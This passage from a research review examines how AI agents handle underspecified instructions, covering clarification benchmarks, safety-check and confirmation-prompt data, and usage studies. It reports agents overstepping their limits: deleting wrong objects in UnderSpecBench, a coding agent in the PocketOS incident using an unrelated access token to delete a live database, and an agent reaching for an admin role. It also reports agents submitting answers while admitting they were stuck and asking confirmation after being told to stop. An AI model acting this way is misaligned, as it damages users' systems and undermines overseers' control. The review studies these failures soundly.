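Only the two Sonnet models were good at telling incomplete issues from complete ones. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 89% of the time with the strong wording, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 was right 84% of the time with the moderate wording. The strong wording only made Sonnet 3.5 ask more needless questions. Llama asked about nearly every issue once encouraged to ask, while DeepSeek asked less as the encouragement grew stronger. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it repairs complete issues about as well as Claude Sonnet 4, so a model can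 be good at repairing issues without being good at noticing missing information.

These percentages are based on whether an agent asked questions, but an agent can notice a gap without asking. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also looked only at the first three turns, so an agent that explored the code first and asked later would count as having missed the gap. Newer models have since replaced all six they tested.

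In another experiment, the agents did not have to notice the gaps themselves, because the prompt stated that details were missing and required them to ask. GPT-4o played the user, with access to the complete issue and a list of the files to change. Every model solved significantly more issues with the answers than without them, with a relative gain of up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its own score on the complete issues, the two Claude 3.5 models reached up to 80%, DeepSeek reached 59% and Llama 54%. Claude Haiku 3.5 seldom asked when it had the choice but made good use of the answers when required to ask, so its main weakness was in initiating questions.

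### Deep research agents that answer a different question

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) counted agents' questions and also checked their reasoning for signs that they had noticed a gap. They studied deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with citations. To find out what people leave out, they collected 176 cases in which junior researchers had added information to a query after an unsatisfactory answer. The original query lacked a limit on scope, such as a place or period, in 45% of cases, a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%. They then used GPT-5.4 mini to remove or blur the same kinds of information in queries from three existing test sets.

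The model also sorted the agents' runs by whether the agent asked for clarification, stated an assumption and proceeded, or showed no sign of noticing a gap. On a sample of about 192 responses, its labels agreed closely with human labels, scoring 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement. The table shows the results for queries with all three kinds of information missing.

| Agent | Test set | Asked | Stated an assumption | No recognition |
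|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | ResearchQA | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| | ScholarQA-Bench | 1.0% | 12.9% | 86.1% |
| | DeepResearch Bench | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | ResearchQA | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| | ScholarQA-Bench | 12.9% | 13.9% | 73.1% |
| | DeepResearch Bench | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% |
| Tongyi-DR | ResearchQA | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
| | ScholarQA-Bench | 0.5% | 15.5% | 84.0% |
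| | DeepResearch Bench | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% |

The agents asked even less when only one kind of information was missing. When only the scope was removed, each agent asked in at most 1.7% of runs, although the missing scope significantly lowered all three agents' scores on two of the three test sets. The prompt did not warn the agents about gaps, which may partly explain why they asked so rarely. But they usually didn't state an assumption in the report either, although they could always have done so.

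Wen and colleagues scored each report against the original, complete query. Removing all the targeted details from the query lowered scores by 60 to 65% on ResearchQA, 26 to 53% on ScholarQA-Bench and 40 to 45% on DeepResearch Bench. The share of citations that supported their claims did not change significantly, so checking the citations would not have revealed that the reports answered a different question. One query was about an inhaled drug for bleeding after a tonsil operation. Without the mention of the operation, DR Tulu wrote mainly about patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

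The agents' searches offer some evidence of where these readings came from. When queries were vague, more of the search terms did not appear in the query, the earlier searches or the documents the agents had found. Wen and colleagues attribute such terms to what the model learned in training. This fits the idea that a model fills a gap with its most familiar reading without treating it as a choice.

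In three of four conditions, runs in which the agent stated an assumption lost more quality than runs in which it didn't recognize that information was missing. Agents probably notice the larger gaps, which are also harder to guess, so this doesn't show that stating assumptions is harmful. One query said "a fungus" instead of naming a species that traps worms. DR Tulu announced that it would cover two kinds of fungal structure, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. An agent can also be right without noticing a gap. When a query about a skin-disease drug lost the words "moderate-to-severe", the report covered those cases anyway and kept its perfect score. Wen and colleagues did not classify the responses to complete queries, so their study can't show how often the agents see gaps that aren't there.

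### A separate score for the request

Matsnev tried to improve noticing with a prompt alone, which works on any commercial model. Before every action, the agent goes through the following steps in a single response:

1. It reasons about the situation.
2. It scores request uncertainty, u, from 0 to 1, and explains the score. A score of 0 means that the goal settles everything, 0.5 that the user probably has a preference they did not state, and 1 that critical details are missing.
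3. It proposes an action, then scores its confidence, c, that this action will bring the task closer to completion.
4. If u is at least 0.5, the agent must ask for clarification in place of any other action.
5. Both scores and their explanations go into the history that the agent reads at its next step.

The booking agent might report c = 0.95, because buying the ticket is easy, and u = 0.5, because the traveller surely has a home airport. The second score would stop the agent from buying the ticket.

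Matsnev tested the method on simulated online shopping and on household tasks in a text world. Half of the tasks were vague. The vague shopping tasks lacked details such as colour and material, and the vague household tasks lacked either the object or its destination, as in "put a mug somewhere". If an agent asked about a vague task, it received the full goal. For comparison, Matsnev also ran the same models with a prompt that requested only a confidence score for the action but still included an instruction to seek clarification of ambiguous goals.

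The two-score method's F1 was about 0.28 higher on average than the single score's. F1 combines the share of vague tasks an agent catches with the share of its questions that concern vague tasks. The method looks less impressive when judged by how often agents asked questions, which can be calculated from Matsnev's precision, recall and accuracy figures.

| Model | Shopping, vague | Shopping, complete | Household, vague | Household, complete |
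|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 11% | 26% | 48% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 70% | 58% | 93% | 66% |
| GLM-4.7 | 83% | 39% | 61% | 23% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 51% | 51% | 74% | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26% | 84% | 73% | 30% |
| Average, two scores | 48% | 52% | 70% | 34% |
| Average, single score | 14% | 49% | 34% | 17% |

The method helps by catching many more vague tasks, but it does not reduce needless questions about complete ones. Those questions stayed about as common as before in the shopping tasks and doubled in the household tasks. GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B asked more often about complete shopping requests than about vague ones. Perhaps detailed requests are harder to match with a product, and the models treat that difficulty as missing information. Each pair of figures comes from at most 100 tasks, so small differences mean little, but these differences are large.

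The threshold of 0.5 doesn't suit every model. When Matsnev raised it to 0.75, GPT-5.1 asked about only 4% of vague household tasks, down from 48%. DeepSeek still asked about 98% of them and made far fewer needless requests, so its accuracy rose from 0.64 to 0.87. Anyone using the method would therefore have to tune the threshold for each model.

The extra scoring also seems to distract agents from the task. Across all models and test sets, average success fell from 28.6% with the single score to 27.0% with two. GPT-5.1's success rate fell from 32.1% to 19.2% on simulated websites where no one had made the tasks vague. In failed runs, Matsnev found long debates about whether the goal was complete, followed by a cursory justification of the action. He concludes that models should learn this judgment in training.

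### A separate agent that watches for gaps

Another way to relieve the working agent is to have a second agent notice what is missing. Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, did this for software repair. The main agent explores and edits the code. The second, called the intent agent, follows the record of that work, reviews what the main agent proposes to do next and judges whether the brief leaves something important open. If so, the intent agent triggers a question to the user, and the main agent continues with the answer.

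With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair solved 69.4% of underspecified SWE-Bench Verified issues, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could also ask. Daniel Vaughan's *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article for programmers, reports further results from the study. Agents that could not ask solved 54.8%, and agents given the complete issues solved 70.4%, only one percentage point more than the pair. The open-weight model Kimi K2.6 also solved 69.4% as a pair, compared with 61.6% as a single agent.

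The pair also asked earlier, with 85% of its questions coming in the early and middle parts of the run, while the single Claude agent asked 43.9% of its questions in the late part. An agent that has begun a solution has already adopted one interpretation of the brief, and a reviewer that isn't writing the code may more easily notice that other interpretations are possible. But the pair also makes more model calls, so these results don't show how much of the gain comes from separating the two roles.

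Edwards and Schuster conclude that the pair holds back questions on simple tasks. According to Vaughan, the pair with Claude asked questions on 68.8% of the issues and solved 76.9% of the rest, almost the same as the 77.6% solved there by agents that could not ask. This shows that the pair can tell harmful gaps from harmless ones. But every issue in the test was underspecified, including those the pair didn't ask about, which Vaughan describes as already clear. The result therefore doesn't show how often the pair would interrupt somebody who had written a complete brief.

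Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, tested the same design as a baseline for their own method, using 419 underspecified and 80 complete programming tasks. Each underspecified task came with a list of the questions that needed asking. Averaged over four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the separate agent found 23.6% of the needed questions, compared with 19.3% for a plain prompt. But only 33.0% of its questions were needed, compared with 41.6% for the plain prompt. With GPT-5.5, the share dropped from 59.3% to 34.3%. The tasks were short programs, so the separate agent had little work to watch, and Fang and colleagues had an interest in beating it. Even so, the test included complete tasks, and the results provide no evidence that a separate agent asks more selectively. The share combines questions about complete tasks with unneeded questions about underspecified ones,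 so it doesn't provide a false-alarm rate for either.

One method makes the alternative readings explicit. A model repeatedly proposes possible questions, each with two plausible answers, and drops any that the brief already settles. It then writes three programs for each answer and runs all six on the same inputs. The method keeps a question only if the two answers lead to reliably different results. This raised the share of needed questions found to 38.0%, and 45.4% of the questions it kept were needed. Before filtering, about four rounds of proposals uncovered most of the needed questions, along with many useless ones. Models can therefore often produce the right question when told to search for gaps, even if they don't raise it while working. The check works only if the alternatives can be run harmlessly, which is possible with a short program but not with a flight booking.

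### What false alarms cost

Half of the briefs in Vijayvargiya and colleagues' detection test, and in Matsnev's tests, were vague. An agent in ordinary use might receive mostly complete briefs, and false alarms then matter much more. Let b be the share of briefs with a real gap, h the share of those about which the agent asks, and f the share of complete briefs about which it asks anyway. If an answer about a real gap is worth V and a question costs q, an agent that asks does better than one that never asks when

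b × h × (V − q) > (1 − b) × f × q.

In the Sydney example, V is $60 and q is $10. Suppose one brief in ten has a gap. An agent with Claude Sonnet 4's rates under the strong instruction would gain $4.10 per brief from useful questions and lose $0.27 to needless ones. With Llama 3.1 70B's rates, it would gain $4.70 and lose $8.37, so it would do better never to ask. It would also do better never to ask with DeepSeek's rates in Matsnev's shop, where it would gain $3.50 and lose $5.22. If half of the briefs had gaps, all three agents would gain more than they lost. A detector can therefore be useful in an experiment where many briefs have gaps but lose money in work where few do.

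The formula counts one question per brief, but some agents ask many. In Edwards and Schuster's test, Kimi K2.6 asked questions on 87% of the issues and averaged 8.71 questions, while Claude averaged 3.06 on the issues it asked about. Both agents solved 69.4% of the issues.

None of these experiments involves a delegation chain. Edwards and Schuster's two agents work side by side, and their questions go straight to the user. In a chain, handovers can drop facts, so b is probably higher for a subagent than for the agent that talks to the original human. A given rate of false alarms would then do less harm. But q also rises if each question must pass back through other agents.

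## What agents do when they are free to ask or act

An agent that notices a gap in its brief may still act on a guess. A wrong guess about a report or a shopping order wastes some time or money, but an agent that operates a company's computer systems can delete data or cut off customers. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji and colleagues tested agents on operating such systems. The agents could end with a question, but they could also run any command without approval. Each run involved a single agent, so the results apply to delegation chains only by inference.

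### How UnderSpecBench works

The test, UnderSpecBench, has 69 routine software operations tasks, such as deleting an old branch (a separate line of work on a program's code), undoing a faulty release or silencing an alert. Ji and colleagues based every task on a documented incident, a security flaw or a tool's documentation. For tasks that destroy data, one of the incidents they used was the 2017 deletion of a live database at GitLab, a code-hosting company.

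Each task has one correct action on one correct object. The researchers varied three features of the instruction:

| Feature | Levels | Clearest or mildest version | Vaguest or most serious version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | 4 | States the operation in full | Gives little context and hints at a live system |
| Target | 4 | Names one unique object | Uses a phrase like "the old one", which fits several objects |
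| Reach of the damage | 2 | Places the operation on a contained system | Places it on a shared or live system, where a mistake affects others and is permanent |

This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task and 2,208 prompts in total. Ji and colleagues wrote the clearest version of each task by hand and produced the other 31 by swapping phrases. The three features match the action, the object and the environment, which are three of the four attributes that determine whether an operation is permitted under a US government standard for access control. The fourth, the identity of whoever is acting, stays the same throughout.

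The agent works in a container, a sealed-off computing environment with its own files and tools. Simple tools are real, while heavier services are imitations that return the same messages and errors. After the run, a program compares the system's state before and after, along with the log of commands, against a list of what the agent should have changed and what it should have left alone. It checks whether the agent

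1. performed the intended action on the intended object,
2. touched a wrong object, or
3. went further than the task required.

A safe success meets the first condition and neither of the others. An overstep meets the second or third. If the task is to remove one expired branch, deleting a colleague's branch or using a command that also removes other branches is an overstep. Fixed rules decide these outcomes, so no language model has to judge whether an action was safe. A model only classifies the final messages of agents that took no action as asking, refusing or deferring. A human annotator agreed with it in 85 of 100 cases and found seven others unclear.

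### How often agents overstepped

Ji and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode, an open-source harness. They also tested Haiku in Claude Code and Codex-5.1-mini in Codex, the harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI make for their own models.

| Model and harness | Safe success | Overstepped | Asked | Deferred | Oversteps as a share of runs with an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
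| Haiku 4.5, OpenCode | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% | 10.4% | 58% |
| Haiku 4.5, Claude Code | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% | 7.0% | 56% |
| Codex-5.1-mini, OpenCode | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% | 25.7% | 56% |
| Codex-5.1-mini, Codex | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% | 18.6% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-v4, OpenCode | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% | 4.2% | 56% |

When agents acted, they overstepped in 55.8 to 67.8% of cases. The paper's abstract presents this range as a share of all runs, but that share was 27 to 46%. The paper also lists the share of runs in which the agent accomplished nothing, but these figures can't match that definition, because adding the shares of safe successes and oversteps gives totals of 115 to 121%.

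DeepSeek had the highest number of safe successes and of oversteps, because it acted in 83% of runs while the others acted in 48 to 58%. When it acted, it was about as reliable as Haiku. A test that counted only correctly completed tasks would rank DeepSeek first without measuring the extra damage.

The next table shows how the three features of the instruction affected the agents. The last three columns cover only runs in which the agent acted. The figures combine all five configurations and are weighted towards DeepSeek, which contributed more scored runs.

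| Change in the instruction | Agent acted | Safe success | Wrong object | Went too far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, clearest to vaguest | 70.9% → 59.5% | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% | 31.4% → 87.0% |
| Intent, clearest to vaguest | 72.3% → 58.5% | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% | 47.3% → 66.3% |
| Damage, contained to far-reaching | 65.5% → 64.0% | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% | 54.9% → 54.3% |

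A vague target did by far the most harm. At the vaguest level, agents still acted in about six runs out of ten and nearly always overstepped when they did, so they overstepped in about 54% of all runs at that level. Some of the drop in safe successes comes from the test's design, because most guesses have to fail when "the old one" fits several branches and only one counts as correct. But the design doesn't explain why the agents guessed so often. In the logs, they picked a plausible object from the surroundings and went ahead without confirming it.

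Under the rule that asking is better when q < (1 − p)L, an agent with an 8.6% chance of guessing right should ask whenever a mistake would do more than about 1.1 times as much harm as asking. Deleting the wrong data nearly always does more harm than that.

Even when the instructions named the target exactly, agents overstepped in about a third of the runs in which they acted, mostly by going too far. This was partly because some of those instructions were vague about the intent. Vague intent was less harmful than a vague target, probably because an agent that knows the exact object can often work out what the user wants done with it.

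The possible damage barely affected whether agents acted, though a cautious person would hesitate more before changing a live system than a test copy. The largest difference in any configuration was five percentage points, for Codex-5.1-mini in OpenCode. However, only the wording changed between the two versions, so an agent that inspected the system may have found no sign of greater danger. The vaguer levels of intent also hinted at a live system, and agents acted less often at those levels. The experiment therefore shows that one kind of warning in the text had little effect, not that agents ignore danger.

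The type of system made a much larger difference. In seven of nine areas, where the agent usually had to change a single item, it went too far in 14 to 38% of runs, compared with 59.8% for deployment and network traffic and 77.2% for infrastructure and monitoring. In those two areas, an agent often has to edit settings that many services share, so a change meant for one service can affect the rest. The infrastructure figure is a rough estimate, since the paper lists seven infrastructure tasks in one place and three in another.

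### Which gaps lead to questions

Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but vaguer intent and greater possible damage had no such steady effect. As the intent became vaguer, Haiku in Claude Code asked in 30.2%, 33.9%, 63.1% and then 49.6% of runs. When the possible damage increased, its rate of asking rose only from 42.0% to 47.1%.

Ji and colleagues attribute this to whether each gap gives the agent something specific to ask about. If the target is missing, the agent can list the branches and ask which one the user means. If the intent is very vague, no single missing fact stands out, so the agent guesses or stops. A warning about damage signals danger but doesn't identify a missing fact.

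The explanation fits the results, but the experiment didn't test it directly. Giving agents a list of possible intentions would test it, by showing whether they then asked about vague intent as readily as about vague targets. The explanation also covers only part of the pattern, since Haiku still asked more when intent was vaguest than when it was clearest.

In terms of the basic rule, these agents respond to their chance of being right but hardly to the cost of being wrong.

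### The model, the harness and the ask tool

Most of the variation in asking came from the model. In the OpenCode harness, Haiku asked in 38.3% of runs, Codex-5.1-mini in 10.5% and DeepSeek in 1.7%. Changing the harness mattered less for Haiku, which asked in 44.5% of runs in Claude Code. But Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, where it was more likely to defer. DeepSeek ran only in OpenCode, so its low rate might depend partly on the harness.

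Ji and colleagues conjecture that the deciding difference between harnesses is an ask tool, a built-in function for putting a question to the user. A model may be more likely to ask when its list of possible actions includes such a tool. But they didn't test this by adding the tool to a harness or removing it from one, and harnesses also differ in other ways, such as the instructions they give the model. The tool is not enough for every model, since Gemini 3 Flash had one in Gulati and colleagues' free sessions and never used it.

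More questions also didn't mean fewer mistakes. Codex-5.1-mini's rate of asking was 21 percentage points higher in Codex than in OpenCode, yet it overstepped about as often (32.6% of runs compared with 32.2%), and its safe successes fell from 25.3% to 15.5%. In net terms, almost half of the additional questions replaced correct actions, and the rest replaced dry runs, refusals and runs that ended without a usable message. Haiku did slightly better in Claude Code, with 1.6 points more safe successes and 0.9 points fewer oversteps.

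Ji and colleagues recommend harnesses with an ask tool and suggest that a harness should reject a final message that is empty or contains only an incomplete dry run. Their results support this advice as a way to turn silent stops into questions, which is useful if somebody is there to answer, but don't show that an ask tool prevents wrong actions. Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small models from an earlier generation, and current ones may behave differently.

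### How often agents ask in everyday use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 interactive sessions in which people used Claude Code for real work. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its questions increased faster with complexity than interruptions did.

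Not all of these stops concerned an unclear brief. Anthropic grouped the common reasons on both sides:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To add technical context or correct it | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
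| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only about one stop in eight was explicitly about a vague request, although some stops to offer a choice between approaches probably also came from an unclear brief. Claude itself classified the reasons for stopping. Anthropic cautions that the agent may have asked unnecessary questions or stopped at the wrong moments.

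Newer, independent data suggest the opposite. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in 3.0 to 3.2% of turns, where a turn is everything the agent does in response to one message. Users interrupted it in 3.5 to 5.2% of turns, and they objected to or corrected its work after about 46% of their prompts.

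Baumann and colleagues were surprised to find a much lower rate of questions than Anthropic had. The difference could come from the users, since developers who publish their logs are early adopters and may not be typical. The two teams may also have counted different things as questions. Anthropic's data end in early 2026 and the newer collection runs to September, so Claude Code also changed over that time. It is therefore unclear whether Claude Code asks more often than its users interrupt it.

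Most turns may not need a question, so a low rate of questions isn't necessarily a fault. Many corrections follow from errors in the code, which a question would not have prevented. Knowing why users objected helps to estimate how many corrections come from unclear briefs. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to search 20,574 sessions for moments when a developer corrected the agent or pushed back. A second check removed poorly supported cases, leaving 16,118 cases. About 5,800 of the sessions came from an earlier release of the SWE-chat collection, so the two studies overlap.

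In 26.95% of the cases, the agent had misread what the developer wanted, and in 44.10% of those the instruction had left out something important. One agent, for example, took pagination to mean loading more items as the user scrolls, when the developer wanted numbered pages. So about 12% of all cases were wrong guesses about an underspecified brief, or roughly one for every eleven sessions.

This estimate could be too high or too low. GPT-5.4's judgments about causes matched those of human experts only 72% of the time. Developers also often don't notice a silent guess, or fix it by hand without mentioning it, and the method misses those cases.

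Most of the friction came from sources other than ambiguity. In 38.33% of cases, the agent broke an explicit constraint, and asking questions doesn't help when an agent ignores instructions it already has. Some agents broke constraints by continuing to ask for confirmation after the developer had told them to stop. Most mistakes were repairable. In 90.5% of cases, they wasted the developer's effort or reduced the developer's trust but did no lasting damage to a system.

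Baumann and colleagues found that the agent handed at least one task to a subagent in 48% of Claude Code sessions, but they counted only the questions put to the user. Tang and colleagues merged each subagent's output into the turn of the agent that started it. So neither study measures how often a subagent asks questions of the agent that briefed it.

### The PocketOS deletion

The best-known recent example of an agent guessing on a live system comes from PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a test copy of its software, when it had a problem with its login credentials. It looked for a workaround and found an access token, a digital key, in an unrelated file.

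The agent used this token to delete a storage volume that held PocketOS's live database at Railway, the company that hosted its systems. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion in a post on X, which Information Age, an Australian technology publication, reported in detail. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's system didn't require confirmation. The recent backups disappeared too, and some rental firms had no record of customers arriving to collect their cars. Railway later recovered the data.

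Ji and colleagues use the incident as an example of underspecification. The AI Incident Database entry they cite describes a staging task and a token with very broad access, but it doesn't attribute the deletion to an ambiguous instruction. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that nobody had told the agent to delete a database, and that it chose deletion as a step towards fixing something else. Crane, who blamed Railway for much of the damage and so had opposing interests, also reported that the agent acted on its own initiative, despite explicit safety rules in the project's settings.

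The PocketOS agent came up with the deletion itself, so this was not simply a case of misreading an ambiguous request. In UnderSpecBench, by contrast, the user always wants some operation, and the agent may be unsure which one or on what object. The PocketOS agent lacked permission for a destructive step and didn't know which system the volume belonged to. Its brief was underspecified only in the broad sense that it apparently didn't say what to do if the agent's credentials failed. A more precise description of the staging task might not have prevented the deletion, but asking first probably would have.

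Crane also asked the agent for an explanation, and it replied that it had "guessed instead of verifying". This reply is weak evidence of why the agent acted, though many people took it as a confession. Live Science notes that a model generates such text from patterns in its training and the current conversation, and that agents can favor answers that please the user.

The guess did so much harm because of the access PocketOS's token gave and the way Railway handled deletions. The token covered everything in the PocketOS account, although Railway also offered narrower ones. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the same command directly did not. Abdelwahab reports that Railway has since added the 48-hour delay there too. The change doesn't make an agent more likely to ask, but a wrong guess does much less harm if somebody notices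 it within 48 hours.

### Confirmation prompts and everyday risk

Ji and colleagues switched off confirmation, so no person approved individual commands. The test may therefore exaggerate everyday risk if people usually supervise agents more closely. Anthropic's data from early 2026 partly support this objection. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The 73% figure is an upper limit, because the classifier sometimes misidentified actions as having human involvement. Involvement also fell from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones.

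The mix of prompts in UnderSpecBench also makes its averages unsuitable as estimates of everyday risk. Only 138 of the 2,208 prompts, about 6%, state both the intent and the target in full. Workplaces also have records and colleagues that could help an agent identify the right object. Ji and colleagues describe the results as a stress test, not a prediction of how often incidents will happen.

But a confirmation prompt protects users only if they read it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the prompts asking for permission to run a command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with such prompts switched off. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session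 and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

If people caught oversteps in UnderSpecBench at the average rate of the testers in Anthropic's experiment, the share of runs with an overstep would fall only from 27–46% to 23–40%. The actual drop may be even smaller, because the commands in that experiment were obviously dangerous, whereas a command that deletes the wrong branch looks much like one that deletes the right branch.

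In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its paid plans. In this mode, a separate automatic check reviews each action and blocks those that seem destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. Cursor has a similar mode, which interrupts the user at least once in about 7% of chats. Those interruptions are requests for permission, so they don't measure how often the agent asks what the user meant.

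An automatic check can also catch some actions that exceed a clear request. When someone at Anthropic asked for read-only access to billing data, Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, and the check stopped it. But if a user only asks for "the old one" to be removed, the check may have no more information than the agent about which object the user means. Anthropic's tests don't measure how often the check catches wrong guesses like this.

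People seem to pay more attention when an agent asks them to approve a plan than when it asks to run a single command. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of single commands. Plans and commands differ in many ways, so the format may not explain the whole gap. Still, a plan that names the branch an agent intends to delete gives the user a chance to correct a wrong guess before it does harm.

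## Asking for the right fact and using the answer

A question improves the outcome only if it concerns a fact that matters, the answer contains that fact, and the agent uses it. Four experiments from 2026 gave agents somebody to ask and measured at which of these steps they failed. Each paired one agent with one user, nearly always simulated, so the results apply to delegation chains only by inference.

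### Gaps that surface during the work

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on gaps that are hard to see from the brief alone. The benchmark comes from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers. Half of its 300 tasks are repairs to real programs, and half are questions that the agent must answer by querying a database in SQL. Specialists altered every task to contain three to five obstacles. Across all tasks, 42% of the obstacles are missing facts, 36% are ambiguities, and 22% are contradictions. In one SQL task, the agent must count "quick pit stops", but the brief doesn't define "quick". In another, it must find statistics about northern California, but the brief names schools in the south.

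An agent usually finds these obstacles only after it has looked at the code or the database. When Elfeki and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 on the SQL tasks, it found 63% of the obstacles with access to the databases and 11% without. An agent that asked all its questions before starting would therefore miss most of the obstacles, even though Gulati and colleagues found that some answers lose much of their value early in a run.

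The agent can question a simulated human. A language model compares each question with the list of obstacles and returns the exact answer if the question targets one of them. Otherwise it replies only "irrelevant question". Broad questions get no answer, and a question that covers several obstacles gets the answer to one at most. Elfeki and colleagues kept only tasks that models solved at most 5% of the time without asking, so guessing is very unlikely to succeed. At least one model also had to solve each task about 90% of the time when given all the answers.

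Their main score, Ask-F1, combines precision (the share of questions that target an obstacle) with the share of obstacles found:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × share found / (precision + share found)

Suppose a task has five obstacles and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each uncover a different obstacle. It has found 80% of the obstacles with a precision of 8%, so it scores

2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / (0.08 + 0.80) = 0.145, or 14.5%.

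An ordinary average of the two figures would be 44%. An agent that found the same four obstacles with five questions would score 80%. Ask-F1 penalises agents that ask about everything, but it ignores the stakes. A needless question lowers the score by the same amount whether missing an obstacle would mean losing ten dollars or a whole database.

The table shows how four models did. The first two columns of figures are pass@3 scores.

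| Tasks | Model | All facts given | Ask tool only | Obstacles found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| | GPT-5.4 Pro | 86% | 17% | 23% | 38% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 60% | 47% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 62% | 62% |
| Program repair | GPT-5.3-Codex | 72% | 3% | 26% | 69% |
| | GPT-5.4 Pro | 64% | 2% | 31% | 61% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 7% | 38% | 57% |
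| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 12% | 36% | 28% |

The agents could have obtained every missing fact by asking, yet their success rates fell by 53 to 82 percentage points. Part of the reason is that one unresolved obstacle is enough to fail a task, so an agent that misses a moderate share of obstacles can fail most tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 found 62% of the obstacles in the SQL tasks, which had four on average, and solved 38% of those tasks. An agent that finds each of four obstacles independently with probability 0.62 would find all four in 15% of attempts (0.62⁴), and would do so at least once in three attempts 38% of the time. The exact match is partly luck, since the same calculation gives about 1% for GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 17%.

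The models also failed in different ways. The two GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task and usually acted on a wrong belief. In one case, GPT-5.4 Pro wrote a query that used a column named "economic_resilience", although the documentation stated that the column did not exist in the live database. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per SQL task, many of them too broad to get an answer.

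Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway. *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a short article about the results, reports that this happened in 45% of Claude's "alignment failures", runs where an agent pursued the wrong goal or made something up. That figure comes from only 20 failures, all in SQL runs without the ask tool. With the tool, the share was 40%, again of 20 failures. The sample is small, but it fits the earlier evidence that agents can notice a gap and still not ask.

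### Newer models and everyday harnesses

Newer models do much better on HiL-Bench. In early December 2026, Scale Labs' public leaderboard for the test, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, listed Meta's Muse Wonder at 79.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3%. These scores are unlabeled but appear to be pass@3 across both kinds of task. Some of the rise seems to come from a change in how Scale runs or scores the test, because Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 24% in the spring to 38.3%. Even so, the best model scores about twice as high as Opus 4.6 on the same leaderboard.

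Training may explain part of the improvement. Elfeki and colleagues trained a mid-sized open model to ask targeted questions, and its Ask-F1 rose by 28 points on SQL and 17 on program repair. Two thirds of the HiL-Bench tasks are public, so developers could have used them in training. Scale does not report how the newer models score when given full information, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap remains.

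The leaderboard mostly uses SWE-agent, a research harness, with instructions to ask a knowledgeable human about anything the agent can't resolve. In a follow-up study, *HiL-Dynamics* (May 2026), Trinh, Luu and colleagues ran HiL-Bench tasks in harnesses that programmers use every day. Claude Code, Codex and Google's Antigravity each have a built-in tool for asking the user, but the agents seldom used it. Some of these harnesses strongly discourage or prevent questions once an agent has moved from planning to writing code.

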